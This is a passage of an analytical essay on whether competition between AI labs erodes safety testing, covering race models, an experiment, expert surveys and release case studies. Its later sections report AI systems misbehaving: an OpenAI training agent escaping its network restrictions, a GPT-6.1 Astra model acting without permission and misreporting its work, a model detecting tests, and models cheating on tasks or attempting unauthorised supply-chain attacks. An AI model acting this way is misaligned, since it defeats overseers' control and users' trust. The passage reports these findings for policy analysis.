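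These numbers illustrate an argument and don't measure the industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then sets the contest's strength to produce that result. The 7.5% is therefore what remains after the other two parts, and nobody has observed it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a racing lab demands only 1.7% for a month's delay, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no contest of any strength produces the assumed race. The common rule's 0.06% is also close to a complete halt in research, which goes much further than Amodei or Demis Hassabis has proposed.

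The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one of the three labs cut its research to the level of the common rule, the others would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone, but it is large for one company acting alone. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the model leaves out the researchers and chips that would move to the lab's rivals.

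In the model, labs race harder when they feel safer, which offsets part of the benefit of requiring more safety work. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord asks for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it could lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

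Gan finds that the pressure would also disappear if every lab published its capability research at once. None could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open-source releases don't remove the pressure, because they come late, they leave out much of the research, and foreign rivals can read them too.

### Many small firms or a few large ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

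When there are more than a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explained that firms do this "because other firms are racing." A firm that quits would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

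Suppose a firm values winning at 10, a rival's victory at 0 and a disaster at −50, and that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it. Winning is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rivals are going to build it regardless, staying out is worth −10, while joining gives the firm some chance of −2 instead.

This is one answer to the charge that Google's leaders understand the danger and speed up anyway. They could be sincere about the danger and still race, without being reckless or hypocritical. But a firm in that position should welcome rules that slow everyone down, since it would gain from them. How a company lobbies may therefore be better evidence of its sincerity than how fast it works. O'Callahan's appeal to colleagues to weaken Google's resistance to regulation suggests that, in late 2025 at least, he thought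 the company was opposing rules that a sincere firm would welcome.

Limiting the firms' computing power would not always help. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are only a few firms, more resources also allow more safety work, and the risk of disaster can fall. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious.

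Models differ on whether a careful firm makes its rivals more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, the others should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' reaction depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small, they speed up in response to a little restraint, and in Gan's main case they hardly respond at all. Anthropic's founding idea, that a careful company at the frontier improves the rest, thus depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

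### People in a laboratory race

All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other company.

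In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 in a tie.

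A player who won or tied risked a setback if they had chosen Unsafe in any round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models play the same game, states that a player who had a setback lost the prize and everything they had earned during the game. The risk of a setback equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player with a 90% maximum who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 60% risk.

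Even at the 90% maximum, a player can gain a lot by choosing Unsafe once. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once, against a rival who never does, finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, which is worth about 99 points on average. Choosing Unsafe in all nine rounds would be worth only about 12. So each player has an incentive to be slightly less careful than the other, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

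Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe often in every group, and almost equally often at 60% and 90%. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to imitate their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, after adjusting for the player's own last move and position. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later. But the effect of the rival's last move was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the model the researchers had planned in advance, which allows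 for some pairs being more reckless overall than others.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. I would not rely on this experiment to predict that Google takes more risks when its models are behind.

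The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because everyone had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no say. And the participants were members of the public playing for points, without the lawyers, regulators and safety staff who surround a chief executive. The imitation is still worth taking seriously, since it appeared among people who had far less money at stake than Google does.

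### What experts expect

Experts on AI consider competition one of the technology's most serious dangers. In late 2025, 272 of them took part in a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that "competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of a list of 24 risks.

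On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. They apparently think the pressure to race can be reduced.

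The survey is weaker evidence than it looks on whether competition makes firms careless, because it defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of companies releasing unsafe systems. Experts could say how bad that would be, but the question already assumed that it happens. Their percentages are also averages of personal beliefs, and one of the two examples of a catastrophe, a million deaths, is much worse than the other, a financial loss of $100 billion. When all the experts chose their three greatest worries, competition was not among the five most common answers.

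In their comments, though, the experts described the same mechanism that appears in the models. Saeri and colleagues explain that a developer who slows down for safety bears the full competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to society.

### When safety sells

The main objection to the view that competition makes firms less careful is that safety may make a product better. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every precaution slows a team down. But Mark Zuckerberg argued that an agent that follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell. Years earlier, a participant in the *AI Arms Race* discussion argued similarly that a team whose system lets useless or malicious programs thrive will not make much progress in the real world.

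The first model can include this with one change. A team's score becomes c − k × s, where k is the net amount by which each unit of safety lowers the score. In the original model k = 1. If safety work adds back half of what it takes off the score, k = 0.5. The follower then has to lower its safety level by more to raise its score by the same amount, and the leader chooses s = min(1, lead/(k × e)). With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, halving k raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. At k = 0.2 the leader chooses complete safety. If safety work adds back at least as much as it takes off, k is zero or less, every team chooses s = 1, and competition makes AI safer.

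The value of k depends on the kind of safety. It is probably low for reliability, which customers notice every day. It must be close to 1 for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because hardly any customer would notice if a firm skipped them. It may even be above 1 for filters that also block harmless questions, which is consistent with Sergey Brin's complaint that Google's products had too many filters.

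A more realistic version of the model would therefore let teams take some precautions without falling behind. Suppose that precautions up to s = 0.5 help a team's product enough to make up for the work they take, and that each one beyond that sets the team back by the full amount. Neither team would then go below 0.5. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could choose 0.7, since the follower could overtake only by giving up precautions that help its own product. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%, but the remaining risk would come entirely from dangers that customers don't pay to avoid, and rivalry would still discourage firms from dealing with those.

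Competition has made firms less careful in some industries but not in others. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete hard to reach the market first but rarely sacrifice safety to do so. Doctors and patients strongly prefer medicines with a proven record, and regulators require extensive testing before a drug can be sold. AI customers find safety much harder to judge and may choose a model for its features instead. In finance, where faster trading brought large profits, firms adopted trading algorithms before markets had adequate circuit breakers to halt a sudden fall, and this contributed to flash crashes.

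In the first model, a legal minimum like the one for medicines would raise the worst team to the minimum and also let the leader be safer. Suppose the law required s to be at least 0.8, with e = 1 and a lead of 0.2. The leader could then choose complete safety without losing its lead, because the follower could overtake only by going below 0.8. But a regulator would have to tell 0.8 from 0.6, and the tests that firms now run on frontier models can't measure safety nearly that precisely.

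## Have rivals changed what is released and when?

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to copy a reckless rival, but they were playing for points. Journalists have described a few of real AI firms' decisions to launch products in enough detail to test whether rivals influenced those decisions.

### What would count as evidence

Launch dates alone prove little, because the firms release so many products. If a firm's rivals together make 40 notable launches a year, on random days, the chance that at least one falls within two days of any given launch by the firm is about 42%. A firm may also choose a date to draw press attention away from a rival without shortening its tests.

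An internal document that gives a rival's product as the reason for a decision would be much better evidence. So would a change in a firm's review rules soon after a rival's launch, or a test that took less time than the firm had planned. Timing is persuasive when nothing else explains it, such as when a firm brings a launch forward by months just after learning when a rival plans to launch.

Changes to a firm's testing matter more for safety than changes to its release date, because a firm can complete every test and still launch a month early, or skip half of them and launch on schedule.

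### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. LaMDA was fluent enough that a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed earlier that year that it was sentient. In April 2026 Sundar Pichai said Google had held its chatbot back because its answers were sometimes inconsistent or risky. According to LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed*, he said the model had not had enough reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers train it towards the highly rated ones. He added that Google set an especially high standard for anything connected with Search.

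Pichai had an obvious reason to describe losing the lead as a principled choice, but a CNBC report from December 2022 partly supports him. According to the report, he and Jeff Dean had told employees that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation. That is a commercial reason as well as a safety reason. Google also earned most of its money from advertising, much of it shown next to search results, and a chatbot might make those results unnecessary. Caution did Google little harm while no rival had a popular chatbot.

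Google changed its rules within two months of ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved teams onto AI products. In January the newspaper described an internal presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane". Under this plan, Google would push the employees who check whether technology is fair and ethical to approve AI products faster. It would also help development teams carry out their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted. Sam Altman called this disappointing and wrote that OpenAI would "continually decrease the level of risk we are comfortable taking" as its models became more powerful.

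The presentation is unusually good evidence because it was an internal document describing new review rules, and Google wrote it just after a rival's success. LaMDA can't have become much safer in those weeks, so the new rules are hard to explain without ChatGPT.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. This suggests that investors punish a hasty launch, at least when the error is public and easy to check.

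Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. According to The New York Times, two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the review group, had overruled its risk evaluation. One employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and another had received scuba-diving advice that could have caused serious injury or death. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and warnings.

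Of everything known about Google, this comes closest to showing that its leaders see a danger and release anyway. But the danger was limited. Bard could mislead its users, but it was far too weak to plan a serious cyberattack, and Google labelled it an experiment. A company might reasonably accept that risk with a chatbot and still refuse to accept it with a frontier model of 2026.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

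A launch 16 months after Altman's remark raised doubts about OpenAI's own caution. The company presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. These were among the first tests under OpenAI's new safety framework. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testers knew whether the model was safe to release.

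OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. It also said it had held back some of the model's audio and video features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the tests had been adequate, but that the company was rethinking its approach and this had not been the best way to run them.

The Post's account is strong evidence that a deadline shortened the tests, but weaker evidence of why OpenAI chose that deadline. Families suing OpenAI for damages allege that it had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, and that Altman brought the launch forward when he learned the date of Google's event. This is so far only an allegation, and the families have a financial interest in it. If internal messages confirm it at trial, there will be a nearly complete case that a rival's date led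 OpenAI to launch earlier and test for less time.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, when they had once had months, according to eight people familiar with the work. Some testers of o3, a then unreleased model, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI.

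OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can make up for shorter testing periods when the tests repeat a known procedure. A program can send a model thousands of dangerous requests overnight, which would take a team of people weeks. Automation is much less useful for finding dangers that nobody has thought of yet. OpenAI assessed GPT-4 for about six months, and one person who had tested it told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. Testers with only a few days would probably miss such abilities, however fast their software is.

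Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance quoted in Fortune, suggested that Google might have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests. He also offered a more innocent explanation, that Google had only held back the results.

### A delay for quality

Rivals can also make a firm release a model later. On May 19, 2026, Google wrote that it was using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and looked forward to "rolling it out next month", but it did not release the model in June. According to Search Engine Journal's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, Google changed the model's training data in late June to improve its programming, but the results were disappointing. Ten current and former employees described frustration inside the company and concern that Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing better models.

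Some accounts also mention safety. Digital Trends' *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* lists "increasingly strict AI safety requirements" among the things that slowed Google down. Its only specific support is Google's statement that it was discussing testing standards and AI safety with the US government. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* mentions the same work with the government, along with layers of management and competition for computing power. Neither article reports that the model failed a safety test.

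A shortage of chips may explain part of the delay. Dias (2026), in *Nothing is on Fire at Google*, notes that Google's cloud business was booming in the second quarter while a lack of computing power held back Gemini's coding work. Outside customers were renting chips that Google could have used to train its own model. Dias says he doesn't know how Google's managers divided the chips, so this explanation is only a plausible inference.

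The best explanation for the delay is still that the model wasn't good enough at programming. Rivals mattered because they had raised the standard a new flagship had to meet. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that fears losing gives up precautions and finishes sooner. But a firm whose model would look second-rate may gain more by waiting. Such a delay doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, since engineers who spend the extra weeks improving a model's programming may also make it better at cyberattacks.

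By late July, Pichai was telling investors that Google needed Gemini 4 to compete at the next frontier (Southern, 2026, *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*). Google seems to have abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

### Did Google test Argon for longer?

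Pichai's best evidence that Google can be patient is Gemini 4 Argon, which he told Kantrowitz had taken "a bit longer than our other models, given its capabilities". The public dates allow only a rough check of this. In his remarks on the second quarter, in late July, Pichai described Google's "most ambitious pre-training run yet", apparently for Gemini 4. Kavukcuoglu announced Argon about ten weeks later, on September 30, and the public release followed in mid-October. If the training run was still going in late July, Google had at most 12 weeks to finish it, refine the model, test it and fix what the testers found. If the run had already ended, Google had more time. Either way, the public dates don't show when safety testing began. To confirm Pichai's claim, Google would have to publish that date, along with the same dates for an earlier model, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

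There is better evidence that Google tested Argon more broadly. Mowshowitz lists three new assessments in Argon's safety report. They cover how far AI has automated research inside DeepMind, whether people could lose control of Google's models, and how the models tend to behave when they have a chance to cheat or exceed their instructions. Google also expanded several older assessments. This work probably took extra time, which makes Pichai's statement believable.

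But Argon detects tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. A model that detects a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so testers need more time to reach the same confidence. Google may have spent longer testing Argon and still have learned less about how it behaves in ordinary use.

The two weeks between the announcement and the public release are easier to verify. In that time Google gave Argon to selected cybersecurity specialists and said it had to strengthen its safeguards in four areas. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists these as misuse, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and the isolation of the environments where the model works. Two weeks is a short time to make a large change to any of these, but enough to find and repair some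 faults.

Google may have had reasons besides safety for the gap. Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* notes that Google gave the US government early access and announced Argon one day after signing the White House accord. A sudden unrestricted release would have looked bad that week. Google was also short of computing power. Customers used almost 25 trillion tokens in the first 72 hours after launch, about three times as many as with Gemini 3.0, and Pichai said Google was "capacity constrained" in serving the model. A slow rollout would have helped with the shortage.

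Google's choice of users, however, makes most sense as a precaution. It chose people who defend computer systems, and gave them a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had the model. A shortage alone doesn't explain this choice, because a firm that only wanted to ration its chips would give them to its best customers.

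### Four models in seven weeks

After Argon, Google released models so quickly that long tests of each one seem unlikely. Carbon followed on October 28 and Neon on November 18, and with a smaller model called Hydrogen, Google had released four models in the family in about seven weeks. Neon replaced Argon only about five weeks after Argon became available to the public.

A firm can release models in quick succession without shortening its tests. If each model needs eight weeks of testing and the tests overlap, the firm can release one every two weeks. Google also reuses safeguards across a model family, so its testers don't have to start over with each model. But overlapping tests strain the same specialists, and Google had moved about 90 of its testers and other responsibility staff out of DeepMind only that summer.

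The dates don't clearly point to a rival either. Google unveiled Carbon on the day that Alphabet published its quarterly results, which explains the timing at least as well as any launch by OpenAI or Anthropic. Alphabet reported weak growth in search advertising, and its shares fell by nearly 10% in after-hours trading. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*, Pichai boasted of "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier" and of Carbon's first place in an index of AI models. He plainly wanted people to notice that Google was fast and ahead, but that is far from showing that a competitor changed the tests.

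Neon is the more puzzling release. Google gave Carbon first to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. Three weeks later, it released Neon to paying customers on the day it was announced, and reserved only a special cybersecurity version for trusted defenders. Yet Neon is slightly better than Carbon at finding flaws in real software, scoring 90.5% to Carbon's 88.2% on a test called SEC-bench Pro.

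One reassuring explanation is that Google may have had less to learn from another limited preview. According to its *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the new model's real-time safeguards against cyber and biological misuse are comparable to Carbon's, and by November Google had watched similar safeguards operate in Argon and Carbon for weeks. Google also reports that Neon triggered fewer alerts about misaligned behaviour than Carbon and took improper shortcuts on 2.45% of tasks in a test of cheating at programming.

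The less reassuring explanation is that a limited preview would reduce sales of Neon, which Google designed as a faster and cheaper model for everyday business use. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, because they measure Neon's performance, not how long Google spent attacking its safeguards before the launch.

### Claude Mythos and the limits of a good example

Other firms have held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations it trusted, because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Safety explains this choice well, since defenders need time to repair their systems and Anthropic can withdraw access from a few partners much more easily than from millions of users.

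A shortage of computing power is a plausible second reason. Demand for Anthropic's products was growing very fast, and the extra computing power that Google promised that month would not begin to arrive until 2027. Selling a large new model to everyone would have been difficult even if the model had been harmless. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose users based on how much it trusted them. Government pressure is harder to see here than in Google's later releases.

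Google did not immediately follow this restraint. Soon after the preview, Sergey Brin was urging DeepMind to move faster. A firm that announces a powerful model shows its rivals that they are behind, even if it withholds the model. Google copied the limited preview that autumn, but only after months of trying to catch up.

### OpenAI pauses Astra

OpenAI's decisions about its Astra models are the best-documented cases of restraint. On August 7, 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Altman said OpenAI needed "a little longer to do this safely", "but hopefully not too long" (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

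OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributes the company's slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security also caused "significant costs and delays" in research, and many tasks had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems.

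A chip shortage is a poor explanation for all this, because a firm that lacks computing power might postpone a training run but would not choose to add monitoring, which uses even more. Outside pressure is more plausible, since OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing public accident and state attorneys general were asking questions about it. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, thought OpenAI should have paused Astra sooner after the incident, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026). Still, OpenAI had written its critical threshold before the accident, and it acted when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached that threshold.

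ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Altman wanted the whole industry to adopt shared safety standards, but that OpenAI paused without waiting for them. The release was delayed only briefly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI had begun a limited release of GPT-6 Astra by mid-September, about five weeks after the first announcement.

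On September 20, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, but they took about two and a half hours after the alert to stop the run. After the incident, OpenAI again halted work with its most powerful models.

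### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model sometimes continued tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools unsafely and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations.

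OpenAI gave up its launch date despite very strong competitive pressure. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model the day the news came out, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. A named OpenAI official described the model's faults in public. Unlike Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, this decision followed from tests of how the model behaved, and the model had improved in other respects.

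OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* cites a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents and Florida's pending request for an injunction. Launching a more deceptive model then would have given Florida's lawyers an argument. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra already, so by shelving the new model it gave up an improvement rather than its whole place in the market. It planned to train the underlying model further and use it in later versions.

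The faults would also have bothered customers, because a business that asks an agent to update its accounts wants to know what the agent actually did. Mark Zuckerberg's argument that safety and sales go together therefore fits this case quite well. It is less certain that OpenAI would give up a launch over a danger that no customer would notice.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, also had safety problems. In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute found that it was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain. So a model can meet a firm's standard for release and still be worse than its predecessors in an important way.

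### Why Carbon went to a few users first

The reason for Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Carbon is less certain. In one test with its safeguards switched off, Carbon turned 54.8% of the software flaws into working attacks. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that Google was still testing the safeguards when it gave the first defenders access. This is a good safety reason to limit access at first.

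Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models before release, and may have wanted to avoid a dispute with officials. Pichai had also described a shortage of computing power that same month. But Google offered Carbon at the same low introductory price as Argon, which a company trying to limit demand would not normally do. According to Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026), the company gave no timetable for giving ordinary developers and consumers access, while Pichai promised wider access "soon". If he had announced in advance which safeguards had to pass which tests before the wider release, outsiders could have judged whether safety or a schedule determined the date.

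### The cases compared

| Decision | Rival's move | Change in testing | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google holds back its chatbot, until 2023 | No popular rival chatbot | None known | OpenAI launches first | Moderate: safety, reputation and advertising all explain it |
| Google's Green Lane and Bard, 2023 | ChatGPT, then Microsoft's new Bing | Faster reviews and more accepted risk | Public launch despite reviewers' objections | Strong, from an internal presentation and staff accounts |
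| OpenAI releases GPT-4o, 2024 | Google's conference the next day | Catastrophic-risk tests squeezed into a week | Launch on the planned day | Strong for the short tests, weaker for Google's influence |
| OpenAI's testing in 2025 | Competition in general | From months to days, by staff accounts | Faster releases | Moderate: eight sources, but OpenAI disputes that quality fell |
| Google delays Gemini 3.5 Pro, 2026 | Better programming models | No known change in safety tests | Apparently never released | Strong that quality caused the delay |
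| Google releases Argon, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic ahead | Broader, and longer according to Pichai | Two-week limited preview | Moderate for broader tests, weak for longer ones |
| Google releases Carbon and Neon, 2026 | Several close competitors | Unknown | Limited start for Carbon, immediate sale of Neon | Weak for any influence on tests |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, 2026 | None known | None known | Only trusted organisations get access | Moderate for safety, with computing as a possible second reason |
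| OpenAI pauses work on Astra, 2026 | None that explains it | More monitoring and stricter isolation | Limited release some weeks later | Strong for safety, after a public accident |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 | Test results decided the matter | No October release | Strong for safety, with legal pressure as a further reason |

The clearest cases of weaker checks date from 2023 and 2024, and those of restraint from 2026. Firms may have become more careful as their models became more dangerous, or any weak checks on the 2026 launches may not be public yet. Reporters learned of the Green Lane and the week-long tests of GPT-4o from leaked documents and employees.

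The firms that held back in 2026 also did so mostly because of hacking and disobedient agents. Both had just caused public accidents, and customers have their own reasons to fear them. None of these firms delayed a launch mainly because a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

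## Have the firms kept their safety commitments?

In 2023 and 2024 the big AI firms promised to publish how they test their models and what the tests found. Google broke at least the spirit of these promises with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, but has mostly done better since. Several firms have also rewritten promises that had become inconvenient, which is harder to call a breach.

### What the firms promised

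In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. xAI, which Elon Musk announced that month, did not take part. The first commitment listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to have both their own testers and outsiders attack their models to find faults, a practice called red-teaming. The companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released, covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of the red-teaming. They could leave out findings about dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

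The text sets no deadline for these reports. It also covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it isn't clear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each release. If it means July 2023, the promise covers nearly every large model released since then. Otherwise, a firm owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than every existing one.

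The Seoul commitments go further. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on May 21, 2024, although some news reports later dated the summit to February. All six American competitors signed, along with ten other organisations. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text, which contains eight numbered commitments. Four of them matter most for release decisions:

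- Under commitment I, a firm assesses a model's risks before deploying it, and considers the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Under commitment IV, it does not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep the risk below limits that the firm has set in advance.
- Under commitment VII, it tells the public how it is carrying all this out, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
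- Under commitment VIII, it explains "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

The signatories also reaffirmed several older practices, including public reporting on what their models can and can't do. They had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the commitments, their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the reasons in public.

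Google met the Paris deadline. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework to May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments, and the second to February 4, 2025. xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished its framework in August 2025.

### Three weeks without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The White House promise therefore covered the model on either reading, but Google published no safety results with it.

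Google gave two explanations in two days for the missing safety report. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On April 3 Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google used such releases to collect feedback from a limited rollout and would publish a model card when it launched the finished product.

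The rollout was not very limited. According to TIME, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, days before Doshi spoke, explaining in a post on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". A firm running an experiment would have had no reason to hurry. The post is also decent evidence that Google cared more about reaching users quickly than about telling them what its tests had found, though it doesn't show whether Google was responding to a particular rival.

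The model card came on April 16, 22 days after the release. It was short, with only a brief section on safety. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) put off the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and promised a separate report on dangerous abilities soon. On April 28, after people had been using the model for 34 days, Google added the results of specific evaluations. These showed "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but not enough to make the model dangerous by Google's standards.

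The April 28 version also mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them. Google had not answered Fortune's earlier question about whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. A longer report followed in late June.

### The charge and Google's reply

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter on August 29, 2025. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, published the letter. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who compared Google to a carmaker that sells a car and asks drivers to report when the brakes fail.

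*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) summarises the letter's three requests. Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it, whatever its label. It should publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. It should also name the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model, and give the dates of their tests.

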